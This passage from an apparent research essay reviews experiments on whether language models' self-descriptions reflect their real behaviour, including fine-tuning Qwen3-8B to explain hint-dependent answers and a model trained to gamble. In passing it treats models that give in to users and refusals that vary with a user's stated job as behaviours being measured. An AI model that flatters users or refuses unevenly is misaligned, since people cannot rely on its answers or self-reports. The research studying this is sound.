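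Tang and colleagues chose neurons because researchers can set a neuron to an exact value, which nobody can do with a trait such as honesty. Their results still suggest that a developer who trains a model to describe its character, and finds the descriptions accurate, may have taught it to produce them without drawing on the traits. To find out, the developer would have to change a trait without training the model on descriptions of it, then check whether the model's description changes too.

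### Explanations that follow changed behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, ran a test of this kind and found that the descriptions did follow. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. They took the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and kept them fixed. A second part of the training penalised the model for changing its answers to the questions themselves.

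Some answers changed anyway. Suppose the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, so the explanation in the training data is that removing the hint changes the answer. If the trained model now picks B in both cases, it can repeat that explanation or describe its current behaviour. When the two conflicted, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that might depend on whether a story was in the first person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated job.

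The researchers even got this effect with explanations taken entirely from a Llama model, although the two models' behaviour supported the same explanation in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations became less accurate, but they still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's. In another test, the researchers trained the model to answer nonsense questions but not to explain its answers. It explained them correctly 90.5% of the time, while a model without the nonsense training predicted those explanations only at chance.

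The network probably reuses the computation that produces its answers to produce its explanations, because that is the easiest way to produce them. If later training changes that computation, the answers and explanations change together. When Guo and colleagues copied activations from one question to another, the effects on answers and explanations correlated at 0.89. When they trained the model without a penalty for changing its answers, its behaviour moved further from the training data, its explanations fitted the original model better than the newly trained one, and the correlation fell to 0.53. The researchers think the explanations in the training data have to stay fairly close to the model's current behaviour, though an experiment with different learning rates suggests this isn't the only condition.

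The reporting account predicts this, because on that account one process produces both the conduct and the description. It is also good evidence of privileged access, because the trained model's own answers were a better guide to it than the models that supplied the explanations. But each explanation is about a single question that the model can see, so it can work out what it would answer without representing itself as easily influenced.

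### Why a trained quirk is easier to report

When the behaviour of Guo and colleagues' model changed, its description of itself changed too, whereas the models trained on their own records still partly described how they used to behave. *Strangers to Themselves* offers a hypothesis that would explain the difference. When a model reads a question, its activations contain information about the answer it is going to give, so training only has to connect that information to a report. But while the model processes one question, it may not represent anywhere how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Training can then only teach it that frequency as a fact, which becomes outdated when the behaviour changes.

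The lottery model seems to be an exception, since it correctly reported a tendency that covers many situations. But Wang and colleagues studied adapters in similar models and found that the adapters add nearly the same vector to any text, including the question about the model's character. The source of the tendency is therefore active while the model describes itself. An ordinary tendency, such as giving in more often about law than about chemistry, may have no such constant source.

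The size of the quirk matters too. Suppose a model's report R is

R = G + kq + e

where G is what it expects of AI assistants in general, q is how far its own tendency differs from theirs, k is the share of that difference that reaches the report, and e is everything else that affects the answer. Let k be 0.3, and let e typically be about 5 points. If training raises a model's rate of gambling from a typical 50% to 100%, q is 50 and the report moves by 15 points, which is easy to detect. If an ordinary model gives in to users 5 points more often than its rivals, the report moves by 1.5 points, and the noise hides it. The same limited access to its own tendencies would make the first model look self-aware and the second look ignorant.

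The experiments also differ in what the models had to report. The lottery model only had to say which way it leaned overall, while *Strangers to Themselves* asked models where their behaviour was better or worse. A person can know that he is impatient without knowing whether he is more impatient in traffic or in queues. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Contreras compared models' overall levels of caution with their self-reports and still found almost no match.

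An experimenter could test these ideas by scaling the lottery model's adapter from zero to full strength, measuring at each step how often the model gambles and asking it how often it would gamble and how often a capable AI agent would. If only large differences affect the model's description of itself, its gambling should change well before that description does. The question about other agents would serve the same purpose as asking about a stranger's choices. If both estimates rise together, the general concept of risk is probably what affects the model's answers.
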